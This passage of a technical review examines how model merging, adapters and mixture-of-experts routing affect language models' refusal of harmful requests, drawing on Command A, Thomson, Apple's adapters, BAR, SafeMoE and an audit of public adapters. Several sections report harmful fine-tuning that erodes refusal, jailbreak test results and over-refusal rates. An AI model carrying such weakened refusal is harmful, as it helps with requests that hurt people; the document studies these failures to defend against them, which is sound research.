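CoMerge kept the most safety on both Llama models, but its lead over task arithmetic was only 4.2 points on the larger model and 1.3 on the smaller. On Gemma it made almost no difference. Localize-and-Stitch, which learns which small regions of the network to copy from each expert, did much better there but lost about a third of the instruction-following score. CoMerge's clearest gain was in instruction following on the 8B model, where it kept 99.5% of the expert's score, compared with 86.9% for task arithmetic.

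Plain merging put little safety at risk in this test because all five experts came from chat models that were already aligned. Even simple averaging kept about 90% or more of their safety. Zheng and colleagues did not test an uncensored parent, and CoMerge could make that case worse. It always treats the expert's own answer as the better one, so if an expert's training data included harmful requests and the expert had learned to answer them, CoMerge would train the merged model to prefer those answers.

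## Merged models and swappable adapters in shipped products

Most of the merging experiments so far used models with 14 billion weights or fewer and a handful of tests. Companies work at a larger scale and have to meet many more requirements at once. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, averaged a separately trained safety model into its 111-billion-weight model Command A. Thomson Reuters used merging to reverse forgetting after heavy training on legal and news text. It also compared merging with gentler training, though without a separate safety score. Apple designed its on-device model to take swappable adapters.

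### How Cohere built Command A

In *Command A* (2025), Cohere describes a process that alternates between training one model and training several:

1. Train a general model to follow instructions.
2. Train six copies of it on sample answers. The copies specialise in code, safety, maths, multilingual tasks, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources.
3. Average the six into one model.
4. Train six new experts from that average, using preference data or reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers earn scores.
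5. Average those six.
6. Train the result further as a single model, a stage that Cohere calls polishing.

Cohere used a separate recipe for the safety expert, splitting its data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The second group included factual questions on dangerous topics and harmless requests worded like dangerous ones. In the preference stage, Cohere trained the expert on sample answers for safety and preference pairs for helpfulness, with equal weight on each. Cohere found the preference pairs crucial for limiting over-refusal, but less efficient than sample answers at making the model safer. Morrison and colleagues' safety data, by contrast, contained only refusals.

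The process is only partly modular. The experts within a round are independent of each other, but every second-round expert starts from the average of the first-round experts. If the first code expert had weakened refusal, all six second-round experts could have inherited the weakness. Removing that expert later would require repeating the second round and the polishing.

### Choosing the weights by hand

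Cohere used weighted linear averaging. The experts' weights in the average must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. For example, if safety has a weight of 0.20 and the other five experts have 0.16 each, raising safety to 0.30 reduces each of the others to 0.14, an eighth less.

Raising an expert's weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict. Other domains might suffer because their experts have lower weights, but the safety expert's changes can also interfere with another skill directly, so the lower weights aren't enough to predict which domains will suffer most.

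Cohere's staff therefore searched by hand. They raised the weights of experts whose domains were lagging, tried small variations on the best merge so far, and left out one expert at a time to find any that harmed the rest. They used about 500 measures to guide the final model, and testing the candidates took far more computing than merging them.

More complex methods, including SLERP and task vectors, brought no significant improvement. This is not very surprising for task vectors, because when the models share a starting point, the method differs from weighted averaging mainly in that the weights need not sum to one.

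Merging worked better when Cohere made the experts more alike, by starting them all from the same model and training each on some data from the other domains. Even small differences in style or formatting could make two experts conflict when merged, and the strongest maths expert sometimes produced a worse merged model. The teams could work separately, but they had to take each other's experts into account.

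Merging lowered the experts' performance by 1.8% on average, with the largest drop in code. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best expert. Large changes to the weights usually moved a domain's performance by only 2% to 3%, so the unpredictable side effects were mostly small. A little extra training at a low learning rate then brought many measures back to the expert's level or above.

Averaging six experts dilutes each one's changes, yet the experts kept much of their performance. This is likely because they shared some training data, so each had already learned a little of what the others knew. If so, the result is partly due to data mixing, the method that merging was supposed to replace.

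### Command A's safety scores

Cohere tested the finished model on harmful prompts from five categories: misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, sexual content, and violence and hate. The table shows the model's rate of safe answers and two over-refusal rates, all in percent. Command R+ Refresh is the earlier Cohere model.

| Model | Safe answers | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, Cohere's own test |
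|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh | 30.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Command A | 70.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Command A was much safer than its predecessor and refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. It refused slightly more in Cohere's own test, whose prompts came from attempts to find faults in the predecessor.

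Cohere says it weights the five safety categories equally, but the overall scores don't match the averages of the published category scores. Command A's category scores average 73.9, compared with an overall score of 70.4, and its predecessor's average 32.5, compared with 30.2. The improvement is about 40 points either way.

That improvement doesn't show whether merging preserves safety, because the two models also differ in their data and training. To find out, we would need to compare the safety expert, the merged model before polishing, and the final model. Cohere's safety tables include only the final model.

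For code, Cohere does report scores for both the expert and the final model. The final model was worse than the expert at translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python (55.7% against 64.6%), but better at repairing real software (26.8% against 23.4%). Safety could have changed by similar amounts in either direction. An average loss of 1.8% across many measures doesn't rule out a much larger loss in refusal.

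Cohere credits polishing, the training it did after the merge, with the biggest effect on the model's ability to answer safely and helpfully. Cohere first had the merged model write four answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that a scoring model rated highest. It then alternated between preference training and reinforcement learning. In human ratings, polishing raised the model's win rate against GPT-4o from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. *Command A* gives no matching figures for refusal, but Cohere's account suggests that much of the final safety came from training the single merged model.

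### Thomson: train hard, then merge cautiously

Thomson Reuters had to add knowledge to a model that already had its alignment training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B to legal, tax and news work. They first changed how it answered politically contested questions, producing a model called Snowdon. Then they continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, split roughly equally among the company's documents, rewritten versions of them, and general material for replay. They merged the result with Snowdon and finished with DPO and reinforcement learning.

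The continued pre-training was the risky step because it tends to erode what a model learned in its later training. Chen and colleagues first tried to limit the damage with LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each option preserved more general ability, but the model learned correspondingly less about the new domains. After the later training stages, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pre-training, on either domain or general tests.

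They then ran a sweep over three settings:

- Learning rate: 0.000002, 0.000005, 0.00001 or 0.00002
- Training data: 20, 40, 100 or 200 billion tokens
- Merge ratio of the newly trained model to the earlier one: from 1:9 to 10:0, which means no merging

Every candidate received the same amount of later training before the comparison. Chen and colleagues roughly measured training strength by multiplying the learning rate by the number of tokens, and this value varied a hundredfold. Strong training followed by a merge that kept a smaller share of the new weights gave the best trade-offs. These models beat the gently trained ones on both domain and general tests.

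The studies of averaging with an original model lacked a comparison with gentler training, and this is close to one. By the rough measure, training on 200 billion tokens at the highest rate and then merging at 1:9 moves the model about as far as training on 20 billion tokens without merging. If only the distance mattered, the two should perform similarly.

The sweep is good evidence that merging can preserve general skills better than simply training less, although learning rate times tokens is only a crude stand-in for distance. Longer training may find a better direction for the update, which merging then keeps while reducing the update's size, but this explanation is speculative.

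This solution takes a lot of computing. Continued pre-training used more than half of the computing for the final large model, and the merge then removed part of the change it had produced.

### Safety before and after Thomson's training

Chen and colleagues did not report safety separately for the sweep, so the sweep can't show which merge ratio best preserves refusal. They did test the models before and after the full process. The adversarial test has 11,167 cases, including harmful requests, privacy violations and jailbreaks, and another language model judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of cases passed and a score for political neutrality.

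| Stage | Large model: adversarial test | Neutrality | Small model: adversarial test | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 95.9 | 51.5 | 89.2 | 78.5 |
| Snowdon | 78.8 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| Thomson | 93.4 | 97.3 | 89.1 | 98.5 |

The realignment made the large model more neutral but raised its failure rate on the adversarial test from 4.1% to 21.2%. The rate had fallen to 6.6% by the end of the process. The small model, which started from Qwen3.6-35B, hardly changed.

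Merging is unlikely to explain the large model's recovery. Chen and colleagues merged it with Snowdon, which had just lost 17 points, so the merge moved it towards a model with weaker safety than the original Qwen. The later training is a more plausible cause, because its preference data included safety examples and the first DPO stage raised the safety and values score on the team's development tests by about 4.5%.

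In both Command A and Thomson, merging combined or recovered skills, while further training of a single model probably accounted for much of the safety. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that sequential preference training can preserve refusal behavior when its data covers safety.

### Apple's frozen base and adapters

Command A and Thomson both end up as one set of weights. Apple's design keeps adapters separate from the base model while the model is in use, but Apple has recently withdrawn it from outside developers. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who appears to work for Apple replied that the company no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. The question was about custom adapters, so the answer may not apply to those Apple trains for its own features.

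*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes LoRA training that Apple offered to app developers. According to Apple's description, quoted in Durner's *Adapters in Apple Intelligence*, the base model has about 3 billion weights and the toolkit trained rank-32 adapters. The base stays frozen, and an app loads the adapter for its task. Each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, according to *Training Custom Adapters*, an independent guide. Apple's earlier report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), also covers adapters fine-tuned for particular user needs.

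Each custom adapter works with only one version of the base model, which makes sense because an adapter may behave differently on weights it was not trained on. Apple supplied a toolkit with model files for that version, and developers had to retrain their adapters when the base changed. An improvement to the base model's refusals therefore reaches an adapter's users only after the developer retrains it, and the developer then needs to test refusal again.

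Some safeguards sit outside the adapter. Apple starts its safety alignment in the base model, as Durner's quotation shows. The independent *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference* documents that apps can also set guardrails, or safety filters around the model, separately from the adapter. Developers needed Apple's permission to distribute an adapter, though not to train or test one.

The guardrails matter most here because a filter outside the model keeps working even if an adapter has weakened refusal, although it can only stop what it classifies as harmful. Freezing the base model doesn't guarantee that its refusals survive, as Alssum and colleagues' maths adapter showed. Requiring permission to distribute an adapter controls who can ship it but not how it behaves.

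### Why shipping doesn't settle the comparison

A shipped product is good evidence that a method is practical. Cohere showed that separate teams can train a safety expert and five others, then average them by hand to produce a competitive 111-billion-parameter model. But one of Cohere's main reasons for merging was that teams could work in parallel, and that advantage would remain even if merging were slightly worse for refusal.

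To find out whether the merged model was worse, Cohere would have had to train a second model on the combined data and polish it in the same way. Morrison and colleagues could make that kind of comparison because they used a 7-billion-weight model. At Cohere's scale it would be expensive and would produce a model the company didn't plan to sell.

Companies that merge models could answer part of the question with less work by publishing refusal and over-refusal rates from just before and just after the merge, since they already have both models. The comparison would show how much the merge itself reduces safety, before later training hides the effect.

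## Separate experts joined by a router: the BAR system

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, compared separately trained experts with sequential training, retraining and merging on a 7-billion-weight model. Their system, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), keeps separate blocks of weights for each skill inside the model, and a router sets how much each block contributes. BAR comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as does *Merge to Learn*, where adding up the weight changes for three skills wiped out one of them.

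BAR learned all four of its new skills and reliably refused harmful requests. Plain sequential training on the same safety data did too, so the results are little evidence that separate experts protect refusal.

### How BAR adds a skill

The starting model is a version of Ai2's Olmo 2 that has finished general chat training but is poor at refusing harmful requests. Morrison and colleagues added maths, code, tool use (calling outside software) and safety to it.

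Each layer of such a model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which holds the MLP matrices. BAR puts several feed-forward blocks side by side, one per expert. For a token x, their combined output is

p₁(x)F₁(x) + p₂(x)F₂(x) + …

where F₁, F₂ and so on are the experts' blocks and the p's are shares set by the router, which sum to one when all the experts are active. The attention blocks and the layers that read and write tokens are shared by design, so every expert depends on them.

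Building the model takes three stages:

1. Train each expert separately, beside a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward blocks, called the anchor. The new expert's own blocks start from the raw pre-trained model. Maths and code go through mid-training (more pre-training, on text from the domain), then sample answers, then reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Tool use and safety get sample answers only.
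2. Put the anchor and the four experts into one model, and average any shared layers that training has changed.
3. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5% of the sample answers, drawn from every domain.

The router's training data therefore includes safety examples, so unlike a router trained only on skills, this router has a chance to learn to recognize harmful requests.

### Why the isolation is partial

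BAR builds on two earlier systems. Branch-Train-MiX trains complete models separately, turns them into the experts of one model, and trains a router to combine them. FlexOlmo keeps the original model as one of the experts and freezes all the shared layers, so that training changes only the feed-forward blocks. Its design lets a user include or leave out an expert with no further training (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025).

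Both systems were designed for pre-training, and FlexOlmo's strict freezing failed when Morrison and colleagues tried it on later training. Tool use needs new tokens to mark function calls, and a model with frozen token layers couldn't learn them. It scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 19.6 before any tool training and 46.4 when those layers could change. In reinforcement learning on maths, the reward stayed flat when the shared layers were frozen.

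They therefore unfroze the shared layers in steps. Mid-training changes none of them, training on sample answers changes the layers that read and write tokens, and reinforcement learning changes everything shared, including attention. The second stage then has to reconcile four versions of each shared layer:

shared = (maths version + code version + tool version + safety version) / 4

Only the maths and code experts went through reinforcement learning, so the other two still have the original attention blocks. If all four experts are weighted equally, the finished model contains a quarter of the maths expert's changes to attention and a quarter of the code expert's. The safety expert therefore runs with attention blocks it was not trained with.

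BAR combines the experts' shared layers by ordinary linear averaging. This makes an expert harder to remove than in FlexOlmo. Removing the code expert cleanly, for example, requires averaging the shared layers again and retraining the router. The averaging did little harm in these tests. The safety expert scored 94.6 on safety by itself and the finished model scored 94.0. The finished model's maths and code scores were also within a point of the corresponding experts' scores.

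Even with the frozen anchor, BAR's chat score was 38.7, compared with 48.9 for the original model. A copy of the old weights is still in the model, but the router has to give it enough influence, and its output is mixed with the other experts' outputs.

### Safety by method

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with six other ways of using the same data. Their safety score averages five tests. Four measure how well the model resists harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and the fifth measures the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts it answers.

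| Method | Safety | Harmless prompts answered | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.3 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| BAR | 94.0 | 88.0 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 93.9 | 88.8 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| Sequential training | 93.1 | 89.2 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 92.8 | 98.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 90.4 | – | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Merging without mid-training | 78.5 | 98.8 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
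| Merging after mid-training | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The model in the last row was broken, solving 0.5% of school maths problems and answering almost no harmless prompts. Its safety score of 9.1 therefore probably reflects gibberish more than compliance with harmful requests. Mid-training had probably made the separate models too different to average, much as heavy additional pre-training had made DARE fail.

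Merging without mid-training gave a working model, but averaging weakened the safety training along with everything else. The model that kept the experts separate scored 15.5 points higher on safety than the averaged one.

The safety training data draws on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and two of the safety tests come from the same sources. This overlap probably raises all the trained models' scores, but it shouldn't favour one method much over another, since they all used the same data.

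### Did isolation protect refusal?

Morrison and colleagues argue that BAR preserves refusals by giving each domain its own pipeline. In an ordinary pipeline, reinforcement learning on maths and code comes late and safety has no equivalent stage, so the late stages weaken refusals learned earlier.

The argument is plausible, but BAR beat sequential training by only 0.9 points on safety, compared with 11.2 on maths and 7.0 on code. The published tables contain two sets of test results for the complete BAR model. Their averages are close, at 94.0 and 93.8, but they differ by 2.2 points on one jailbreak test and by 2.8 on the harmless prompts. A 0.9-point lead from single training runs could easily be noise.

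Isolation doesn't fully explain the larger gains either, because BAR's maths and code experts had mid-training and the sequential model didn't. Retraining that included mid-training matched BAR on maths and beat it on code by 9.7 points.

The model retrained without mid-training scored 1.2 points below BAR on safety. It averaged 91.4 on the four tests with harmful prompts, compared with 95.5 for BAR, but it failed to answer only 1.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.0% for BAR. Late reinforcement learning may well have made the retrained model less inclined to refuse prompts of either kind, as the argument predicts, though many users would still prefer that model.

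Morrison and colleagues also tested the individual experts before and after reinforcement learning, which is a more direct check. The maths expert's safety score rose from 72.7 to 75.4, while the code expert's fell from 77.3 to 75.3. Neither change looks like serious forgetting, but the experts had no specialised safety training to lose.

Other evidence on this kind of reinforcement learning is mostly reassuring. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that it can improve reasoning without weakening safety. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, recalls that during work on Tülu 3, it taught maths without damaging unrelated behaviour. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that models often stop declining to guess when they don't know an answer. That makes them overconfident, which is a different failure from helping with a harmful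 request.

The sequential model was also trained on safety examples, and its score of 93.1 fits the earlier results on replay and preference training. Isolation should help most when later training contains no safety data, but the comparison doesn't include that case.

### The training data mattered more

Changing the experts' training data had a much larger effect. Morrison and colleagues trained each expert either on sample answers from its own domain alone or on those answers mixed with the general chat data used for the original model. They measured the scores before any reinforcement learning.

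| Expert | Safety: domain data only | Safety: with general data | Harmless answered: domain data only | Harmless answered: with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.2 | 72.7 | 95.6 | 98.4 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 | 62.8 | 99.2 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 87.6 | 88.4 |

Training on maths alone lowered the safety score from the original model's 51.3 to 43.2. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the expert's score fell from 52.8 to 32.2, so it failed on about two-thirds of them. Both scores fell even though the frozen anchor was alongside the new blocks. With general data mixed in, the same design scored 72.7.

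The data therefore changed the maths expert's safety score by 29.5 points, while the choice between BAR, Branch-Train-MiX and sequential training changed the complete models' safety scores by less than one point.

Code and tool data seemed to improve safety even on their own, but the tool expert's safety score of 73.2 is misleading. That expert failed to answer 37% of the harmless prompts, and its chat score had fallen to 21.9. It probably seemed safer partly because it couldn't give useful answers outside tool use.

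It is less clear why general data raised safety so far above the original model's level, since the original had trained on it too. The original may have lost some refusals later, during reinforcement learning to follow instructions precisely, whereas the new experts, which start from raw weights, would have learned them afresh. That would support the argument about late reinforcement learning after all. But Morrison and colleagues give no safety score for the original model before that stage, so this is a guess.

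Mixing in general data is a form of replay, and it would also work in sequential fine-tuning. A developer who trains experts on narrow data and relies on the architecture to keep them safe could end up with something like the first maths expert.

### Adding and upgrading experts

The safety score rose each time Morrison and colleagues added an expert to the model, from 51.3 in the original to 69.5 with maths, 72.4 with code, 74.9 with tool use and 94.0 with safety. Nearly all of the over-refusal appeared at the last step, when the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98.8% to 88.0%.

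But the safety expert came last, so this sequence can't show what happens when a developer adds a skill to a model that already refuses well. The upgrade experiments come closer to testing this, because the safety expert was already in place and only the new expert and the router needed training. Replacing a maths expert trained only on sample answers with one that also had reinforcement learning raised the maths score from 43.2 to 56.2 and safety from 92.9 to 94.0. A newer code expert raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, while safety fell from 94.3 to 94.0.

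Here the modular design has an advantage over sequential training, and these two upgrades show no sign that safety suffers. The separate parts can also be inspected, since Ai2's model card, *BAR*, lists individual experts alongside the original model under an open licence.

The router may need monitoring for safety even in this favourable setting. The maths expert, tested with its anchor, scored 75.4 on safety, but the two-expert BAR model built from it scored 69.5. Because there was only one new expert and so nothing to average, router training is the most likely cause, though random variation may have contributed. Most of the drop came from two jailbreak tests.

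### What the experts cost

Retraining processes every domain again whenever one is added. If each domain takes one unit of training, adding four in turn takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units by retraining and 4 with BAR, plus a little for the router. Upgrading the anchor is the exception, because all the experts then need retraining. Passing on an improvement to the original model's refusals would therefore take a lot of training, much as with Apple's adapters.

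BAR takes a lot of compute to run. Each new expert adds another full set of feed-forward blocks, and BAR's main results come from running all five sets for every token. Morrison and colleagues also tried running fewer sets per token.

| Experts active per token | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 55.1 | 48.5 |
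| 5 | 94.0 | 56.2 | 49.9 |

The model did nearly as well with four active experts as with five. With fewer than four, its maths and code performance collapsed, while safety held up surprisingly well on average. But its failure rate on HarmBench requests rose from 10.9% with all five experts active to 19.4% with one. A company that uses fewer experts to cut running costs should test refusal again, because the model may refuse harmful requests less reliably.

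Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a smaller design, FlexMoRE, in which a Danish team replaced most of FlexOlmo's full-size experts with low-rank adapters. The best version outperformed a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Reasoning needed higher ranks than factual knowledge did. It is unclear what rank refusal would need, and the earlier results on low rank give no simple answer.

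Ai2's *EMO* (2026) presents a model that forms its own specialised experts during pre-training and needs only 12.5% of them for a given task to stay near full performance. Lambert describes another approach, increasingly common in industry, in which developers train specialists in parallel and then distil them all into one model. This removes the extra running cost, but the result is a single set of weights, so a developer can no longer unload one skill.

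### When fine-tuning shifts the router

Even a router that starts out well can go wrong later, if fine-tuning stops harmful requests from reaching the experts that would refuse them.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found signs of this in three mixture-of-experts models. These models had been built that way from the start, with many small experts per layer and no labelled domains. Earlier researchers had found that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts in such models, and that safety drops without them. Kim and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning changes the routing of a harmful request x:

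drift(x) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share that the original aligned model's router gives to expert i, and qᵢ is the share after fine-tuning. The sum runs over all the experts in a layer. If the shares don't change, the drift is zero. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the original router splits a harmful request 90 to 10 between them. An even split after fine-tuning gives a drift of 0.37, and a reversal to 10 and 90 gives 1.76.

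They fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and separately on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and harmful answers rose together in both cases, but much more with the harmful examples. Both tend to increase as training goes on, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

Their remedy, SafeMoE, is a better test because it intervenes on the routing. Before fine-tuning, it records how the aligned model routes 100 harmful instructions. It then pauses fine-tuning about once per pass over the data to penalize drift from the recorded routing. A temperature setting can concentrate the penalty on the experts that originally received the largest shares. The method needs only the harmful prompts, not sample refusals, and it lengthened training by about 2%.

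The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. All the fine-tuning data contained the 500 harmful examples. Of the methods compared, SafeInstr is the closest to replay.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeInstr | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0 | 64 | 41 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
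| Qwen1.5-MoE, database queries | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 |

Task scores stayed within about one point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. After training on 500 purely harmful examples, five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, gave unsafe answers to 67–84% of requests. SafeMoE kept that rate to 2–8%. When training could change every weight in OLMoE, SafeMoE cut the rate from 58% to 2%. Kim and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

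These strong results don't prove that routing was the cause. A router computes its shares from the activations that reach it. The penalty can alter any weight that fine-tuning can alter, so it also pushes those activations back towards their original values on harmful prompts. Matching internal states also protected Alssum and colleagues' model quite well, even though it had no router, so SafeMoE may work partly for the same reason.

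The method also preserves only what the original model could do. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against three kinds of jailbreak that already worked on OLMoE. The share of harmless responses rose only slightly, for example from 47% to 53% on one kind and from 10% to 18% on another.

### Where refusal sits

Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of routing separately from that of the experts. They gave OLMoE full safety training against the three kinds of jailbreak, which raised the share of harmless responses to 99% or 100%. When they then made the trained model route each prompt as the original had, the share fell to between 54% and 61%, still above the original's 10% to 47%. Between about a quarter and half of the improvement remained, depending on the jailbreak, so changes to both the routing and the other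 weights had evidently contributed to it.

Their own method trains a chosen set of experts while keeping the routing fixed, and adjusts the router separately. A model trained this way lost only four to six points when they restored the original routing. Copying just its repaired experts into the original model raised the share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%. Copying separate parts can therefore transfer much of a model's refusal behavior, but not all of it.

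Other researchers consider the router less important. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that routing mostly follows a request's topic, while refusal is largely located in the experts that would handle that topic anyway. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, also conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through a model and that routing statistics are a poor guide to its location.

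Some safety behaviour may lie in shared experts, which many recent models have and which process every token whatever the router does. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained small adapters on the shared experts alone, changing at most 0.25% of a model's weights. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 61.3% to 8.5% on DeepSeekMoE and from 20.7% to 2.4% on GLM-4.7-Flash. Where the safety behaviour lies seems to vary by model, and in Qwen3.5 most of it is apparently in the experts that the router selects.

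The findings conflict less than they appear to. Liang and colleagues studied what safety training changes, and full training can lower the error by changing any part of the model, including the router. Zhang and colleagues studied models that had already been aligned. Refusal could plausibly end up in different parts of the model in the two cases.

The disagreement means that developers cannot rely on stable routing alone as a safety test. The drift measure would be zero if harmful requests reached the same experts as before, even if those experts had stopped refusing them.

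It also raises a doubt about giving safety a separate expert, as BAR does. If routing follows topic, a request for malware will rely heavily on the code expert, which scored only 63.4 on HarmBench by itself. BAR as a whole scored 90.0, so the safety expert evidently still has a strong influence. This may be because all five experts are active, or because the router was trained on safety examples and learned to treat harm as a separate topic.

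A breakdown of BAR's refusals by subject would help to settle this. If BAR complies with harmful coding requests more often than with other harmful requests, other experts are outweighing the safety expert where it is needed most. The obvious fix would then be to mix safety examples into the code expert's training data, which would also make refusal depend less on the router.

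## What can be checked: an audit of public adapters and its limits

The benefit of keeping skills in separate adapters depends on what a developer can find by inspecting them. Simple checks of public adapters catch a surprising number of mistakes, but they can't detect harmful training. Adapters that pass individually can also weaken refusal when combined.

### Two checks before merging

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, started with six public adapters advertised for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two turned out to be faulty. One changed the model so little that it was practically empty, and the other was made for Llama-3, an earlier model. They therefore propose two checks:

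1. The base model listed in the adapter's settings file must exactly match the model that the developer plans to use.
2. The total size of the weight change must be more than 1.0.

They calculate the size as

size = √(Σ ‖sBA‖²)

The sum runs over every matrix the adapter changes, and ‖sBA‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scaling factor s is α/r, or α/√r in one variant of LoRA. Measuring A and B separately would be misleading, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the adapter's effect unchanged.

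The empty adapter had a size of 0.02, while the four sound ones ranged from 1.07 to 16.62. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1.07 would have given the same verdicts.

The second check shows whether an adapter does anything, but an adapter's size is a poor guide to its effect. The smallest sound adapter, for general language tasks, lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.3 points. The largest, for maths, lowered it by 4.7 points, though it was more than 15 times as large. An adapter slightly below the threshold could therefore have a considerable effect. Leaving it out of a merge does no harm, but a developer shouldn't assume it is safe to load.

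### Six out of eighty

To find out how common such faults are, Aharon and colleagues searched the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models. They randomly sampled 40 adapters from the search results for each of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

| Base model | Loaded successfully | Listed another base model | Too small | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
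| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 62 | 41 | 11 | 6 |

Only 6 of the 80 (7.5%) passed. Samples of 40 for each of two Llama-3.2 models and Qwen2.5-7B had pass rates between 7.5% and 12.5%.

The 7.5% is closer to the chance that an adapter picked at random from a search for a model's name fits that model than to the share of public adapters that work. Most of the Mistral adapters were made for version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well there. The Llama counts also don't add up. Removing 15 mismatched and 10 undersized adapters from 35 should leave at least 10, but only 6 passed, and Aharon and colleagues don't explain the difference.

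Even so, mismatches are common enough to matter. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, report that the site hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. They kept 958 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after removing those whose matrices had the wrong shape or contained invalid numbers. Those filters can't detect an adapter made for Llama-3, because the two models' matrices have the same shapes.

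An adapter that passes may also be of little use. When Liu and colleagues merged public adapters with one trained for the target task, adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well as the public ones.

### The adapter made for the wrong model

The Llama-3 adapter shows how much one mismatch can distort a result. Aharon and colleagues added different sets of adapters to Llama-3.1 at full strength and tested each merged model on GSM8K's 1,319 problems and HumanEval's 164 Python problems. Scores are percentages.

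| Adapters added | School maths | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Four sound ones | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| Four sound ones and the empty one | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| Four sound ones and the Llama-3 one | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| Two sound ones and both faulty ones | 49.1 | 40.2 |

The last row is the set they would have merged without an audit. It lost 21.7 points on maths, compared with 9.2 for the four sound adapters. The extra loss of about 12 points came almost entirely from the Llama-3 adapter, since the empty one had almost no effect. A researcher who merged the unaudited set could easily have blamed the merging method for the loss.

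The mismatch itself may not have caused the damage. The Llama-3 adapter had a size of 46, nearly three times that of the largest sound adapter. An adapter that large might also have harmed Llama-3, the model it was made for, but Aharon and colleagues did not test it there.

Aharon and colleagues ran the model with and without each adapter on ten short prompts and compared the predicted next tokens. The most likely token stayed the same 80% of the time with the Llama-3 adapter and 60% to 80% of the time with the sound adapters, so a quick look at the outputs would not have revealed the Llama-3 adapter's problem. The test did identify the empty adapter, which changed none of the predictions.

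The site's description presented the adapter as compatible with Llama-3.1, while the settings file listed Llama-3. The settings file revealed the mismatch, but it is only a text file that the uploader can get wrong or falsify. Apple's rule that each adapter works with only one version of the base model guards against this kind of mismatch.

### What sound adapters cost

Aharon and colleagues then compared ways of merging the four sound adapters. This table comes from an earlier run, so the scores for plain addition differ slightly from those above.

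| Method | School maths | Python | Harder maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain addition | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Addition at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |

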